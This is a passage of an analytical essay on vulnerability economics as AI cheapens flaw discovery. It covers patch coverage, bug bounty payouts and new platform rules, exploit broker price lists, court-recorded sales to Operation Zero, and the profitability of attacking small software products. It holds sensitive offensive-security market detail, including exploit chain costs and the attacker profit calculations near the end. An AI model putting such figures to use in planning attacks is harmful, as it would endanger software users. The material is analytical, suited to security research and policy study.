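Suppose a program has 500 flaws. Its maker used to find 20 a year and fix 15 of them. With an AI model it finds 200 and fixes 60. Coverage, the share of found flaws that are fixed, drops from 75 to 30 per cent, and the number of known, unfixed flaws rises from 5 to 140. But the program is safer, because it now has 440 flaws instead of 485. Sistany accepts that a flaw is equally dangerous whether or not the maker knows about it. He also accepts that a company can improve its coverage by searching less, so he wants companies to publish the scope of their searches alongside their coverage.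 Coverage is therefore a good measure of how much a company does with what it finds, but a poor one of how safe a program is.

Sistany's stronger point is that companies tend to fix the cheap flaws first, which leaves the expensive ones. These are often design mistakes, such as one part of a system trusting another when it shouldn't, and they can be especially valuable to an attacker because so much else depends on them. If so, fixing 60 per cent of the flaws removes less than 60 per cent of the danger. He acknowledges exceptions. A memory error in code that reads files from strangers is usually cheap to fix but can still be worth a lot to an attacker.

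Models can also write patches, but Sistany thinks that writing the patch is usually a small part of the cost of repair. Someone also has to make sure that it breaks nothing else, adapt it to older versions and schedule a release, and customers then have to install it. He cites research systems that produce plausible patches, which stop the known attack and pass the software's existing tests, for more than 80 per cent of the flaws in some benchmarks. But those flaws come with a known trigger and a good set of checks, so they are the easiest to repair.

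Sistany acknowledges that he has argued this rather than measured it, and that he would be wrong if writing patches turned out to be the main expense. His best data cover organisations installing patches for flaws already under attack, rather than software makers writing them. No software maker has published its coverage.

The quality of automatic patches is also uncertain. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six complex, high-impact flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behaviour, and both models had a low success rate. Some patches passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. Six difficult flaws are weak evidence about routine repairs, and the 2,100 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's customers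 patched in three weeks suggest that models already help a lot with those. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a later version of the same service, in which a person still has to review and approve every patch. Drafting patches may therefore become very cheap long before approving them does.

### Which of these costs does an attacker escape?

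| Cost | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Generating candidates | Needs to find as many flaws as possible | Can stop at the first useful one |
| Validation | Has to check every plausible report | Can drop any candidate that leads nowhere |
| Impact | Can often skip it, as Mozilla does | Has to build a working exploit |
| Preparing a repair | Pays for every flaw it fixes | Pays nothing |
| Review and release | Pays for every repair | Pays nothing |

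An attacker also avoids much of the judgement that makes logic flaws expensive to confirm. The owner of the payroll system has to work out whether managers are supposed to see those salaries, while a thief only has to check whether the salaries appear.

Impact is the only part of the model that costs attackers more than defenders, and its cost has fallen steeply. A Firefox exploit by Mythos Preview, with the browser's sandbox removed, costs an estimated $110. That is less than half the lowest estimate for validating one Firefox vulnerability, and the cost of validation depends mainly on wages. Attackers still have to pay to stay undetected and to turn access into money, which are costs defenders don't have.

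An attacker who breaks into a company's bug tracker can also avoid most of the cost of searching and checking. Sistany thinks a list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws is worth more to an attacker than the source code, because the company has already done that work. Such lists used to be short, but a company that now finds thousands of flaws a year may keep them in the same system as its routine bug reports, where the same people can read them.

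The defender's extra expense pays for a repair that, once users have installed it, stops every attacker from using the flaw, including any who have already paid to develop an exploit for it.

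## What do bug bounties show about the supply of vulnerabilities?

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders to report flaws in a company's products. Most publish a price list, based on the severity of the flaw and the product it affects, and pay only the first person to report each flaw. Until September 2026 the chip maker Intel paid between $500 and $100,000. *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* (Antipov, 2026) lists maximum payments of $100,000 for hardware, $30,000 for firmware (the software built into a device), $10,000 for other software and $5,000 for cloud services.

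These prices mostly follow the harm a flaw could do. A hunter who finds a critical flaw in an afternoon earns as much as one who needed six months, so the prices are poor evidence of how much work it takes to find a flaw. The number of flaws found is also hard to interpret. Intel patched 374 vulnerabilities in 2024 and paid bounties for about half of them, according to SecurityWeek's *Intel Patched 374 Vulnerabilities in 2024*. Of the 374, 272 were in software, 81 in firmware and 21 in hardware. Hardware flaws, which pay the most, were the rarest, but this may be because few people have the equipment and training to look for them.

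Google's totals also don't explain why payments rose. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports payments of over $17 million in 2025, a record and more than 40 per cent above the year before. The number of researchers paid rose by only 13 per cent, to 747, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. The average researcher earned about $23,000, roughly a quarter more than in 2024. Researchers may have found more flaws or more serious ones, or Google may have paid better rates. Google paid about $12,300 per report at one invited event for cloud products and about $4,900 at another in Las Vegas. Any of the same causes could explain that difference.

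A rise in total bounty payouts doesn't show how many flaws remain. Payouts also leave out hunters' unpaid hours and failed runs, flaws that a vendor's own staff found, and flaws that outsiders kept or sold to exploit brokers.

### Why the next find usually comes from somebody else

Records of who found what are more useful. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, collected the rewards that 35 public programmes had paid through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for software makers. They then estimated how a researcher's prospects in a single programme change with k, the number of finds:

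chance of a k-th find ∝ k^−1.85

total reward after k finds ∝ k^1.40

Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as k^−0.45. The table shows values from the fitted curves, relative to the first find. The last column is for researchers who spread their work over many programmes.

| Finds | Chance of getting that far | Total reward | Expected payoff, one programme | Expected payoff, many programmes |
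|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 2.6 | 0.73 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 25 | 0.35 | 1.55 |

On these curves, the tenth find pays about three and a half times as much as the first, but a researcher is only about one seventieth as likely to make it. Maillart and colleagues compare this to the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing game in which the pot doubles with every head and the first tail ends the game. Each further toss is half as likely to happen as the one before, which cancels out the doubling of the pot. In a bounty programme, the chance of making each further find falls faster than the reward grows.

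Researchers therefore move on to new programmes, where they do better. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme that opened in a month reduced the reports to every existing one by about 1.2. A programme's weekly finds fell with time as 1/t^0.4, the same exponent Lohn and Jackson used for their bounty hunters. At that rate, doubling the time a crowd spends on a piece of software raises its total finds by only about 50 per cent. Total finds grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds.

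Maillart and colleagues argue that the difference arises because each researcher has a particular mix of skills and habits, can find only so many bugs in a given program with it, and can't easily acquire another. They advise bounty programmes to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than on keeping researchers who have already done well.

The advice is plausible, but the data make the case for it look stronger than it is. The study used data on rewards, so it appears to count only researchers who found something, and software with many flaws will attract and reward more people than software with few. The steep fall in an individual's chances also reflects both researchers who stopped because they had run out of ideas and those who stopped because a different bounty programme looked more profitable. The study had no record of the hours they spent, so it couldn't separate the two.

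### Does a new model act like a new researcher?

Repeated runs of an AI model on the same code find fewer and fewer new vulnerabilities, much as a person's repeated efforts do, even though the model doesn't get bored or leave for a better-paid programme. A different model can then find more, as GPT-6 Astra did where its predecessor had failed. This doesn't always happen, and Mythos Preview added very little to what earlier scanners had found in curl.

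The comparison fails when many people rent the same model. Suppose ten hunters with different skills each report six flaws in a program, with no overlap. The maker learns of sixty flaws. Now suppose all ten use the same model, which can find twenty flaws in that program, and each reports six of the twenty at random. The maker still gets sixty reports, but they cover only about nineteen flaws, and the other forty-one are duplicates. The maker has in effect gained one new researcher, even though ten accounts sent reports.

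Duplicate reports can become a problem even without AI. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a study by Zrahia and colleagues of one platform, which many more hunters joined because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Valid duplicate reports rose disproportionately, and each hunter could expect to earn less for the same work.

The early figures from the AI period look better than this. According to HackerOne, as cited by Antipov, reports rose by 76 per cent in the twelve months to March 2026, while the useful share stayed roughly the same. If "useful" excludes duplicates, the number of new flaws grew about as fast as the number of reports, and the supply across the whole platform showed no sign of running out. HackerOne makes its money from bounty programmes, so it has some interest in this conclusion. It also says that its customers' backlog of confirmed but unrepaired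 flaws grew more than 21-fold.

### Racing criminals to the same flaw

A bounty can also protect users by getting an honest researcher to a flaw before a criminal. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model this as a race that only the first finder wins. The software maker first chooses a release date and its bounties. Then n honest experts and m criminals decide how hard to search for severe flaws. With S = n + m searchers in total, the chance that a given criminal gets there first is

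1/S × [1 + n × K / (S × (S − 1)) × (W/c_b − (p + r)/c_w)].

K is the chance that a severe flaw remains in the released product. W is what a criminal gains from the flaw, p is the bounty, and r is the value of the reputation an honest finder earns. c_b and c_w set the cost of effort for criminals and honest experts. A higher bounty makes the last bracket smaller, so criminals win less often.

In one example, the model has six experts and four criminals, K is one half and both effort costs are 2. In the model's arbitrary units, a criminal gains 20 and an expert gains 2 in reputation. Without a bounty, the criminals win 52 per cent of races. If a successful attack costs the maker 100, the most profitable bounty is 14, which cuts the criminals' share to 43 per cent. The bounty doesn't enter the criminals' calculation in this version of the model, so they search as hard as before and lose more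 races only because the experts search harder.

Gal-Or and colleagues prove that a bounty programme always raises the maker's expected profit when the conditions for one exist. The gain can be small. In their example, the expected cost of severe flaws falls from 26 to about 25.4, and the model leaves out the maker's cost of reading reports. If honest researchers would otherwise publish flaws before a patch is ready, a programme adds more value by preventing this.

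In the example, the maker should offer more for severe flaws when searching becomes cheaper. If the cost of effort falls by a quarter for both sides, the best bounty rises from 14 to about 25, because each unit of reward buys more searching, and the criminals' share drops to 34 per cent. If only the criminals' effort becomes cheaper, the best bounty rises to about 17, and they still win slightly more often than before. The model's criminals ignore minor flaws, so the best bounty for a minor flaw is half the expected cost of leaving it for users to discover, whatever the search costs.

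All of this depends on the two sides looking for the same flaws. Atefi and colleagues' browser data and the low rediscovery rate in the RAND study both suggest that they often aren't. To the extent that criminals search elsewhere, a bigger bounty pays for more repairs but doesn't fix many flaws that criminals would have found.

### Rules against the flood

Reading reports became a clear burden for bug bounty platforms in 2025 and 2026. Oyama and colleagues quote Bugcrowd as saying that its queue grew by 334 per cent in three weeks. They also list new rules on platforms that specialise in cryptocurrency software, where a single flaw can expose a great deal of money. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they have earned a first payment. Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam, and Code4rena limits submissions according to the researcher's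 record. Sherlock has withheld payouts from people with too few valid reports since 2023, before the surge in AI reports.

Such rules burden honest researchers but not criminals, unless a criminal also has a researcher's account. Oyama and colleagues add this burden, and the maker's cost of processing reports, to the model of Gal-Or and colleagues. In the extended model, experts take part only if their expected earnings outweigh the time, deposits or paperwork the rules require.

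In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of experts from about 26 to 9. If processing reports costs nothing, the maker's total cost rises from 13.1 to 14.3 units, because criminals face less competition. The maker saves more from having fewer reports as the processing burden grows, and above a burden of about 0.21 the rules leave it better off. At 0.4, they cut its total cost from 16.8 to 15.7. The threshold is higher for makers with more to lose from an attack, so the rules are more likely to hurt them.

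These results assume that the maker leaves its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a maker that adjusts the bounty gains nothing from the rules, since it can reduce the number of researchers itself by paying less. Platforms might not notice the drop in reported flaws, because the statistics per researcher improve. With fewer rivals, each remaining expert's chance of winning a race rises from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent.

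This analysis leaves out junk reports, which the rules are meant to stop, so it can show a drawback that platforms may have overlooked but not whether the rules are worthwhile overall. The threshold is also in units that no company can look up in its accounts. Oyama and colleagues offer a practical check. The rules certainly helped if the savings exceed the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. If a company saves $400,000 and receives two fewer such reports, the rules helped as long as a successful attack would cost it less than $200,000. Above that, the check is inconclusive, because criminals may never have found those two flaws.

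A filter that removed only junk reports would avoid the trade-off, but it is difficult to build. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys to several programmes, and reviewers closed the reports without payment because GitGuardian hadn't proved that the keys could be exploited, which would have required carrying out an attack.

### Cheaper flaws or dearer proof?

Some bug bounties rose in 2025 and 2026 while others fell. OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. In 2026 Google raised its maximum from $1 million to $1.5 million, for an attack that takes lasting control of a Pixel phone's security chip without any action by the owner. SecurityWeek reports that standard payouts for Chrome flaws fell significantly at the same time, and that Google now strongly encourages hunters to include a patch. Google's new rewards favour flaws that automated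 tools struggle to detect, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*. Google expected some individual payouts to shrink but its total for the year to rise, according to a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, split its programme in two from 27 July.

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
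|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher qualifies for the higher rates with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. Newcomers to the public programme get up to four submissions while they build a record. Two months earlier, GitHub had begun to require a working demonstration of every flaw, and to send merchandise instead of money for reports that led to a fix but showed no significant risk. GitHub welcomes the use of AI if the researcher checks the results before submitting them.

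One explanation for these changes is that ordinary findings have lost value. GitHub uses AI in its own security work, and a company whose own model would find a flaw next week gains only a week from an outsider's report. The cuts to GitHub's public rates support this explanation. The rates fell by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical finding had previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. If GitHub had only wanted better evidence, it would have had no reason to cut the reward for a fully demonstrated critical flaw. The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs for widely used open-source software, made even deeper cuts after a pause in the spring. Antipov reports that its payment for a critical flaw dropped from $9,250 to $2,257, and for a medium one from $1,843 to $297.

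The other explanation is that programmes now pay for evidence instead of volume. GitHub still pays an invited researcher $30,000 or more for a critical flaw that would earn an uninvited researcher $10,000. The flaw is equally dangerous, but the uninvited researcher's report is less likely to be right. If reading a report costs $300 (an invented figure), GitHub recovers the extra $750 it pays for a low-severity flaw by avoiding two or three bad reports per find. To recover the extra $20,000 for a critical flaw, it would have to avoid about sixty-seven. That is possible during a flood of bad reports, but GitHub probably pays some of the premium to keep skilled people interested.

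The first explanation seems to fit routine flaws in heavily searched software, and the second seems to fit severe ones. Software makers could test this by publishing how often outsiders report flaws that the makers' own scans have already found. GitHub's approach also has a drawback if Maillart and colleagues are right, because it gives the best terms to people who have already used up some of their ideas on GitHub and makes it harder for newcomers to start.

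Intel went furthest. In mid-September it replaced its programme, which had promised "monetary rewards for valuable security research", with one that offers only a public acknowledgement. *Intel hat Belohnungsprogramm für Fund von Sicherheitslücken offenbar eingefroren* (Westphal, 2026) notes that the change may be temporary. A flood of AI reports is a plausible cause, but Intel gave no reason.

People keep reporting vulnerabilities when bounties end. Intel's new programme listed 25 submissions by 29 September. Curl ended its bounty in January 2026 and had still received 87 reports by April, a pace of about 325 a year. An older study by Sridhar and Ng, cited by Oyama and colleagues, covered more than 3,800 programme-months on HackerOne and found that bounty size had only a weak effect on the number of reports. But curl's maintainer has said that lower rewards put off some highly skilled researchers,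 and Intel paid its highest rates for hardware flaws that few people can find. Only 21 of those were patched in 2024, so Intel could take a year or more to notice if outsiders stopped looking for them.

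## Why do exploits still sell for millions if flaws are cheap to find?

In September 2026, one of the models in Xint's test found a critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine for $4.24. Two years earlier, the exploit broker Crowdfense had offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit and up to $7 million for an iPhone one. Exploit brokers buy exclusive exploits and resell them, mostly to governments.

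Part of the gap comes from comparing a single flaw with a complete exploit chain. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the security company XBOW combined three zero-days to get from a web page to running code on a Windows computer. One researcher, directing AI agents, built the chain in six days for about $40,000 in AI charges. He estimated that a team of four would once have needed six to nine months. At the $210,000 per person per year that Ablon and Bogart assumed for salary and overheads, that labour would have cost $420,000 to $630,000.

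So the cost of a chain may have fallen to about a tenth. The six-day figure somewhat overstates the AI's speed, because XBOW set itself the challenge in January and its first complete chain took two months. But even the $630,000 cost without AI is only about a fifth of Crowdfense's top offer. Unless four in five such teams failed, the offer was already far above the cost of the work before AI was involved.

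### What the buyer gets

*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes four goods that news reports tend to lump together: flaws, primitives, chains and access. A primitive is a proven way to get one useful effect out of a flaw, such as changing a piece of memory. Access is what the final customer wants, such as a target's messages or location. The offers in the millions are only for chains that work reliably, that nobody else has and that the target won't notice.

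The customers are mostly states and their suppliers. The Russian broker Operation Zero claims to resell to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government, according to Uren (2025). Companies that sell surveillance as a service also need exploit chains, but can spread the cost over many customers. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices, includes a leaked 2016 price list from NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for the first ten phones. Seven such customers would bring in about $8 million, enough to cover a $7 million chain, though each extra customer increases the chance that somebody detects the exploit.

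A buyer who inspects an exploit before paying learns the secret, and the seller can't prove that nobody else knows it. The parties therefore spread out the payments. Ellis reports that Maor Shwartz, who founded a brokerage, described his terms at a conference in 2019. The seller got nothing up front, a share after the buyer had tested the exploit for about two weeks, and the rest over three to six months. The brokerage took 15 per cent from governments and 17 per cent from companies.

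Trust between buyers and sellers also matters. Mark Dowd, whose former company sold exploits to Western governments, told an interviewer that it accepted new customers only if existing ones vouched for them. If other suppliers and their customers behave the same way, a newcomer who builds an exploit chain with AI for $40,000 may find no buyer at the top price.

Criminals also buy exploits, in a cheaper and faster market. Antipov's *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются* (2026) describes a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of exploits on sale in criminal forums from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32 per cent of the advertisements and WordPress, mostly its plugins, for 15 per cent. Some deals closed in under six hours. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) adds that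 77 per cent of the flaws on offer never received a public description. BI.ZONE did not confirm the sellers' claims, so either the flaws have stayed secret or many of the exploits never existed.

### Advertised offers

Brokers kept their prices private until November 2015, when Zerodium published a list. Its chief executive joked that the first rule of the business was never to discuss prices publicly (Security Affairs, *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*). In September 2015, the company had run a $1 million promotion for iPhone exploits (Hackett, 2015, *Jailbreaks wanted*). A year later, it tripled its standing offer from $500,000 to $1.5 million (Reisinger, 2016, *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*). Most of the other figures below come from the compilation, and the last comes from ForkLog.

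| Date | Broker | Highest offer, iPhone | Highest offer, Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $80,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $500,000 |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $3 million |
| August 2025 | Operation Zero | $2.5 million | |
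| August 2025 | A new startup | $20 million, any smartphone | |
| 2026 | Crowdfense | $7 million | |

In its 2024 price list, Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $9 million for a chain of exploits that arrives by text message and needs no action from the phone's owner.

These figures are all advertised maximum offers, not records of sales. A broker can advertise $20 million at no cost if nobody delivers an exploit that meets the terms in the small print, and the publicity attracts sellers with less valuable exploits. Anyone can publish such a list, and in July 2026 a company called IRIS C2 was offering $10,000 to $7 million. Krebs (2026), in *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup*, found that the people running it were two convicted felons whose recent ventures included fake intelligence companies.

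### Recorded sales

The best recent evidence of real prices comes from a theft. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, a defence contractor that makes exploits for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight of its tools and sold them to Operation Zero under a false name. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives the terms of three contracts from the court records:

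| Date | Price in the contract |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | About $240,000 |
| December 2023 | $2 million |
| June 2025 | $500,000 |

The June 2025 price was split into one payment of $300,000 and two later payments of $100,000. Williams' contracts generally entitled him to money once the buyer had checked that the code worked, and to more if it kept working. For one tool, he also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

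The compilation's claim that Operation Zero's $20 million offer was 124 times what it really paid rests on an unfair comparison. The figure for what it paid, about $162,000 per exploit, comes from dividing the $1.3 million that Williams received by eight exploits. But the $1.3 million counts only up-front payments, and the contracts promised more than $4 million in total, or about $500,000 per tool. The $20 million was also for a complete attack on a phone, whereas Williams pleaded guilty to stealing "cyber-exploit components" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*). According to the court record, the $2 million contract matched a bounty Operation Zero had advertised three months earlier. So the broker agreed to an advertised price at least once, though whether it paid in full is unknown.

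Williams was also an unusual seller because he had paid nothing to develop the tools. He estimated that his sale of at least two of them cost Trenchant, his employer, $35 million. That is an estimate of the company's loss, not the price the exploits sold for.

Other recorded sales are older. The FBI paid the security company Azimuth $900,000 in 2016 for a way into one locked iPhone. Leaked emails show that Hacking Team, an Italian surveillance company, paid $95,000 for a Windows exploit offered at $150,000 and $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit offered at $100,000. According to the compilation, which cites research by Dellago and colleagues, brokers have typically paid 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximum. At those rates, a $7 million offer would mean a payment of $2.1 million to $4.9 million, still dozens of times what XBOW spent on AI.

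### What sets the price

Pesoli and colleagues treat an exploit's price as depending on its usefulness to the buyer, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk, and available substitutes. Production cost matters mainly because it limits supply.

The same flaw can be worth several times more to one customer than to another. In a 2007 paper, the security researcher Charlie Miller described selling a Linux vulnerability. One US agency offered him $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

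Exclusivity can be worth as much as the exploit itself. In 2024 a forum seller asked half a bitcoin for a flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software, or one bitcoin for exclusive possession. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records a listing for a complete iPhone exploit chain at $17,000 for exclusive use and $900 to $3,000 for shared use. Nobody has verified either seller's claims, and the iPhone chain is probably not what the seller says it is, since $17,000 is about 0.25% of Crowdfense's top offer.

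Attackers do use shared exploits. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes a criminal group that bought online advertisements to infect outdated iPhones and steal from cryptocurrency wallets. The group used more than 480 advertising domains between May and November 2026. It hadn't written its exploits, which were of a quality usually associated with governments.

Legal risk limits whom a seller can approach. A US court sentenced Williams to more than seven years in prison in February 2026, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero the same day. Sellers may also end up in court over who owns a trade secret. Chawake (2026) reports in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* that a judge ordered a researcher in July 2026 to take an iPhone exploit offline after a lawsuit accused him of stealing trade secrets. Antipov (2026) reports in *Уязвимость в iPhone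 нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть* that nobody had told Apple about the flaw.

Cheaper substitutes limit the price of exploits. According to Ellis, the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged its government customers $10,000 to $75,000 per compromised email account, and about $55,000 for breaking into a Vietnamese ministry. A customer who only wants to read somebody's email has no reason to pay millions for a chain of phone exploits if a contractor will break into the account for $75,000. Buyers therefore pay the highest prices when cheaper methods have failed or when trying them would alert the target.

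### Why the offers rose and then stopped

The top iPhone offer rose fourteenfold between Zerodium's 2015 list and Crowdfense's 2024 list, or about 37 per cent a year. Part of the reason is that phones and browsers got harder to attack. CPO Magazine notes that an attack on a phone now generally needs several vulnerabilities, each of which might once have sold well separately. People in the trade also attributed Crowdfense's 2024 prices to this added difficulty, according to a report that Pesoli and colleagues cite. But if labour alone determined prices, XBOW's result suggests that they should now be falling steeply.

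Another explanation is that nearly all the value lies in a few flaws. A forum seller in 2024 asked for about $1,000 for a zero-day in an internet-connected device, and TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* finds that Crowdfense pays much less for flaws in the equipment at the edge of company networks than for other exploits. On this view, the thousands of flaws that models now find have little effect on the price of a phone exploit chain, because hardly any would help to build one. This explains how cheap flaws and expensive chains can coexist, but not why a model that gets better at finding flaws in general wouldn't also get better at finding the valuable few. The XBOW chain suggests that models are getting better at both.

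Buyers may also be paying mainly for secrecy. That would explain why prices were far above the cost of labour even before AI, and it fits with buyers paying in stages. If so, cheaper discovery affects the price mostly by changing how long a flaw stays secret.

The price lists may be out of date. Crowdfense's top iPhone offer is the same in 2026 as it was in 2024. If it had kept rising by 37 per cent a year, it would have reached about $13 million by 2026. But Crowdfense's 2019 and 2024 lists were five years apart, so two years without a change is weak evidence of what the broker now pays in private.

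These explanations are compatible. Harder targets probably explain much of the rise in prices up to 2024, and secrecy probably explains much of the margin over labour costs. Because the price lists are updated with a delay, they shouldn't be expected to show a change that began in 2026.

### Is discovery becoming a commodity?

Writing for AISLE in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that vulnerability discovery isn't becoming a commodity, because top exploit prices have kept rising. He cites $1.5 million in 2016, $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 million to $9 million "today", even as fuzzers, code scanners and finally AI made flaws easier to find. If supply were growing in the part of the market that matters, he says, prices there would fall.

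The last of his figures matches Crowdfense's 2024 list. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was not yet writing complete browser exploit chains, so prices rose before AI could have added many such chains to the supply. The prices show that a decade of fuzzing didn't make phone exploits cheap, but they are too early to show AI's effect.

His argument about exclusivity is better. Searchers who share a public model tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw that everyone can find is worth almost nothing as a secret. The valuable flaws are then those that only one party's tools can find. He says that different search systems run on the same code find few of the same flaws. This is consistent with what depthfirst found in FFmpeg after two other teams had searched it.

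Low overlap also weakens Vlcek's argument. If ten companies with different systems each find flaws that the others miss, the supply of exclusive flaws grows, which should lower prices. Vlcek would probably answthat few of those flaws are in phones and browsers, or good enough to use in an exploit chain. AISLE sells AI discovery, and it benefits if customers believe that an ordinary model won't find exclusive flaws.

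### Exploits that expire sooner

*Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), from the New York security firm Margin Research, uses the term "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models search constantly. The software's maker doesn't know about the flaw yet, but the buyer has to assume that somebody else will find it soon. D'Antoine expects the market for such exploits to swing quickly between glut and shortage, with more risk for both buyers and sellers. She also maintains that half-days still have value, though her firm works in offensive security and has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

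Some evidence suggests that exploits now have shorter lives. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities doubled in 2026. XBOW nearly lost one version of its exploit chain when it learned that Google already knew about one of the flaws the chain relied on. XBOW recovered only because it had built the chain from interchangeable parts and had spares. Ellis thinks the RAND study's average of 6.9 years almost certainly overstates how long an exploit lasts now, but nobody has published a newer measurement.

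Shorter lives hurt long chains most, because a chain breaks when any of its links does. At the RAND study's rediscovery rate of 5.76 per cent a year, a chain of three flaws has an 84 per cent chance of lasting a year. If each flaw had only an even chance, the chain's would be one in eight. (Both figures assume that the flaws come to light independently and that the seller has no spares.)

If exploit chains stop working sooner, the effect on their price depends on what the buyer needs. Suppose an agency pays $6 million for a chain that works for 24 months, or $250,000 a month. If chains start to last only six months, the same monthly rate would come to $1.5 million per chain. An agency that could do without the access might refuse to pay more than that, so the price of a chain would fall by three quarters while a month of access would cost the same. An agency that could not tolerate a gap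 might keep paying $6 million per chain and buy four times as often. A seller whose costs had fallen to $50,000 per chain would do well either way, provided enough chains sold before they stopped working.

Maintenance adds to the cost of an exploit. In one of Ellis's examples, a $7 million chain needs $200,000 of upkeep a month, which brings the total over two years to $11.8 million. AI could reduce the cost of upkeep as well, and a supplier who can replace a broken link in days has a much better product than one who needs months. Buyers might then pay for a guaranteed period of access and let the supplier choose which flaws to use.

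### What cheaper chains would do to prices

A lower price for an exploit chain doesn't prove that AI has made chains cheaper to produce, because the buyer may be paying less for something that will stop working sooner. The clearest sign of cheaper production would be a lower price per month of working access to the same target, on the same terms, with no weakening of the target's defences or fall in demand. It would also help to know how much of the payment buyers defer. If they defer more while the total stays the same, they expect chains to stop working sooner. If the total falls while the deferred share stays the same, increased supply is the more likely explanation.

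Prices for single flaws would probably fall before prices for full exploit chains. Models already find single flaws cheaply, but a full chain still needed an expert to choose the targets, challenge the agents' results and decide which pieces to join. Google's rewards moved in this direction in 2026, when it cut standard payouts for Chrome flaws but still paid XBOW $250,000 for a complete chain.

As of late 2026, no fall in public broker prices could be attributed to AI. Operation Zero cut its price from $20 million to $2.5 million in August 2025, but a rival was offering $20 million at the time and models weren't yet building complete browser chains. Williams' contracts fell from $2 million to $500,000 between 2023 and 2025, but they were for different tools. The cost of producing exploits appears to have fallen, though the evidence is largely XBOW's own account of one chain.

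Real sale prices take years to become public. Williams signed his first contract in April 2022 and pleaded guilty in October 2025. If a broker bought an AI-built exploit chain in the summer of 2026, a similar delay would put its price in the public record around the end of 2029.

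## Which targets become worth attacking when discovery is cheap?

Most software has never appeared on an exploit broker's price list. Brokers pay for exploits in phones, browsers and messaging apps with millions of users, and criminals have also preferred popular products. In their May 2025 paper on monetising exploits, Carlini and colleagues explain this preference with the formula given earlier, which multiplies the profit per victim by the number of victims and subtracts the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw.

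An attacker has to understand a program before finding a flaw in it, and this takes about as long for a program with a thousand users as for one with a million. Popular programs are harder to attack because more people have tested them, but the difficulty doesn't grow in proportion to the number of users. A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to exploit than one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Carlini and colleagues estimate that even if the exploit cost only $1,000, the attacker would have to reach at least several thousand users to make any profit, which implies earning well under a dollar per user.

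Suppose an attacker earns 25 cents per user. The table below gives invented numbers of products in the market and the profit from attacking one product at three costs. The first cost, $30,000, is Ablon and Bogart's estimate of the labour before AI. The last, $20, is the reported cost of finding a flaw in a WordPress plugin.

| Users per product | Number of products | Profit at $30,000 | Profit at $1,000 | Profit at $20 |
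|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 10 | $470,000 | $499,000 | $499,980 |
| 200,000 | 100 | $20,000 | $49,000 | $49,980 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | Loss | $4,000 | $4,980 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | Loss | Loss | $480 |

At $30,000 per exploit, 110 products are worth attacking. At $1,000 the number rises to 1,110, and at $20 all 11,110 are worth attacking. The profit from each of the largest products rises by only about 6 per cent.

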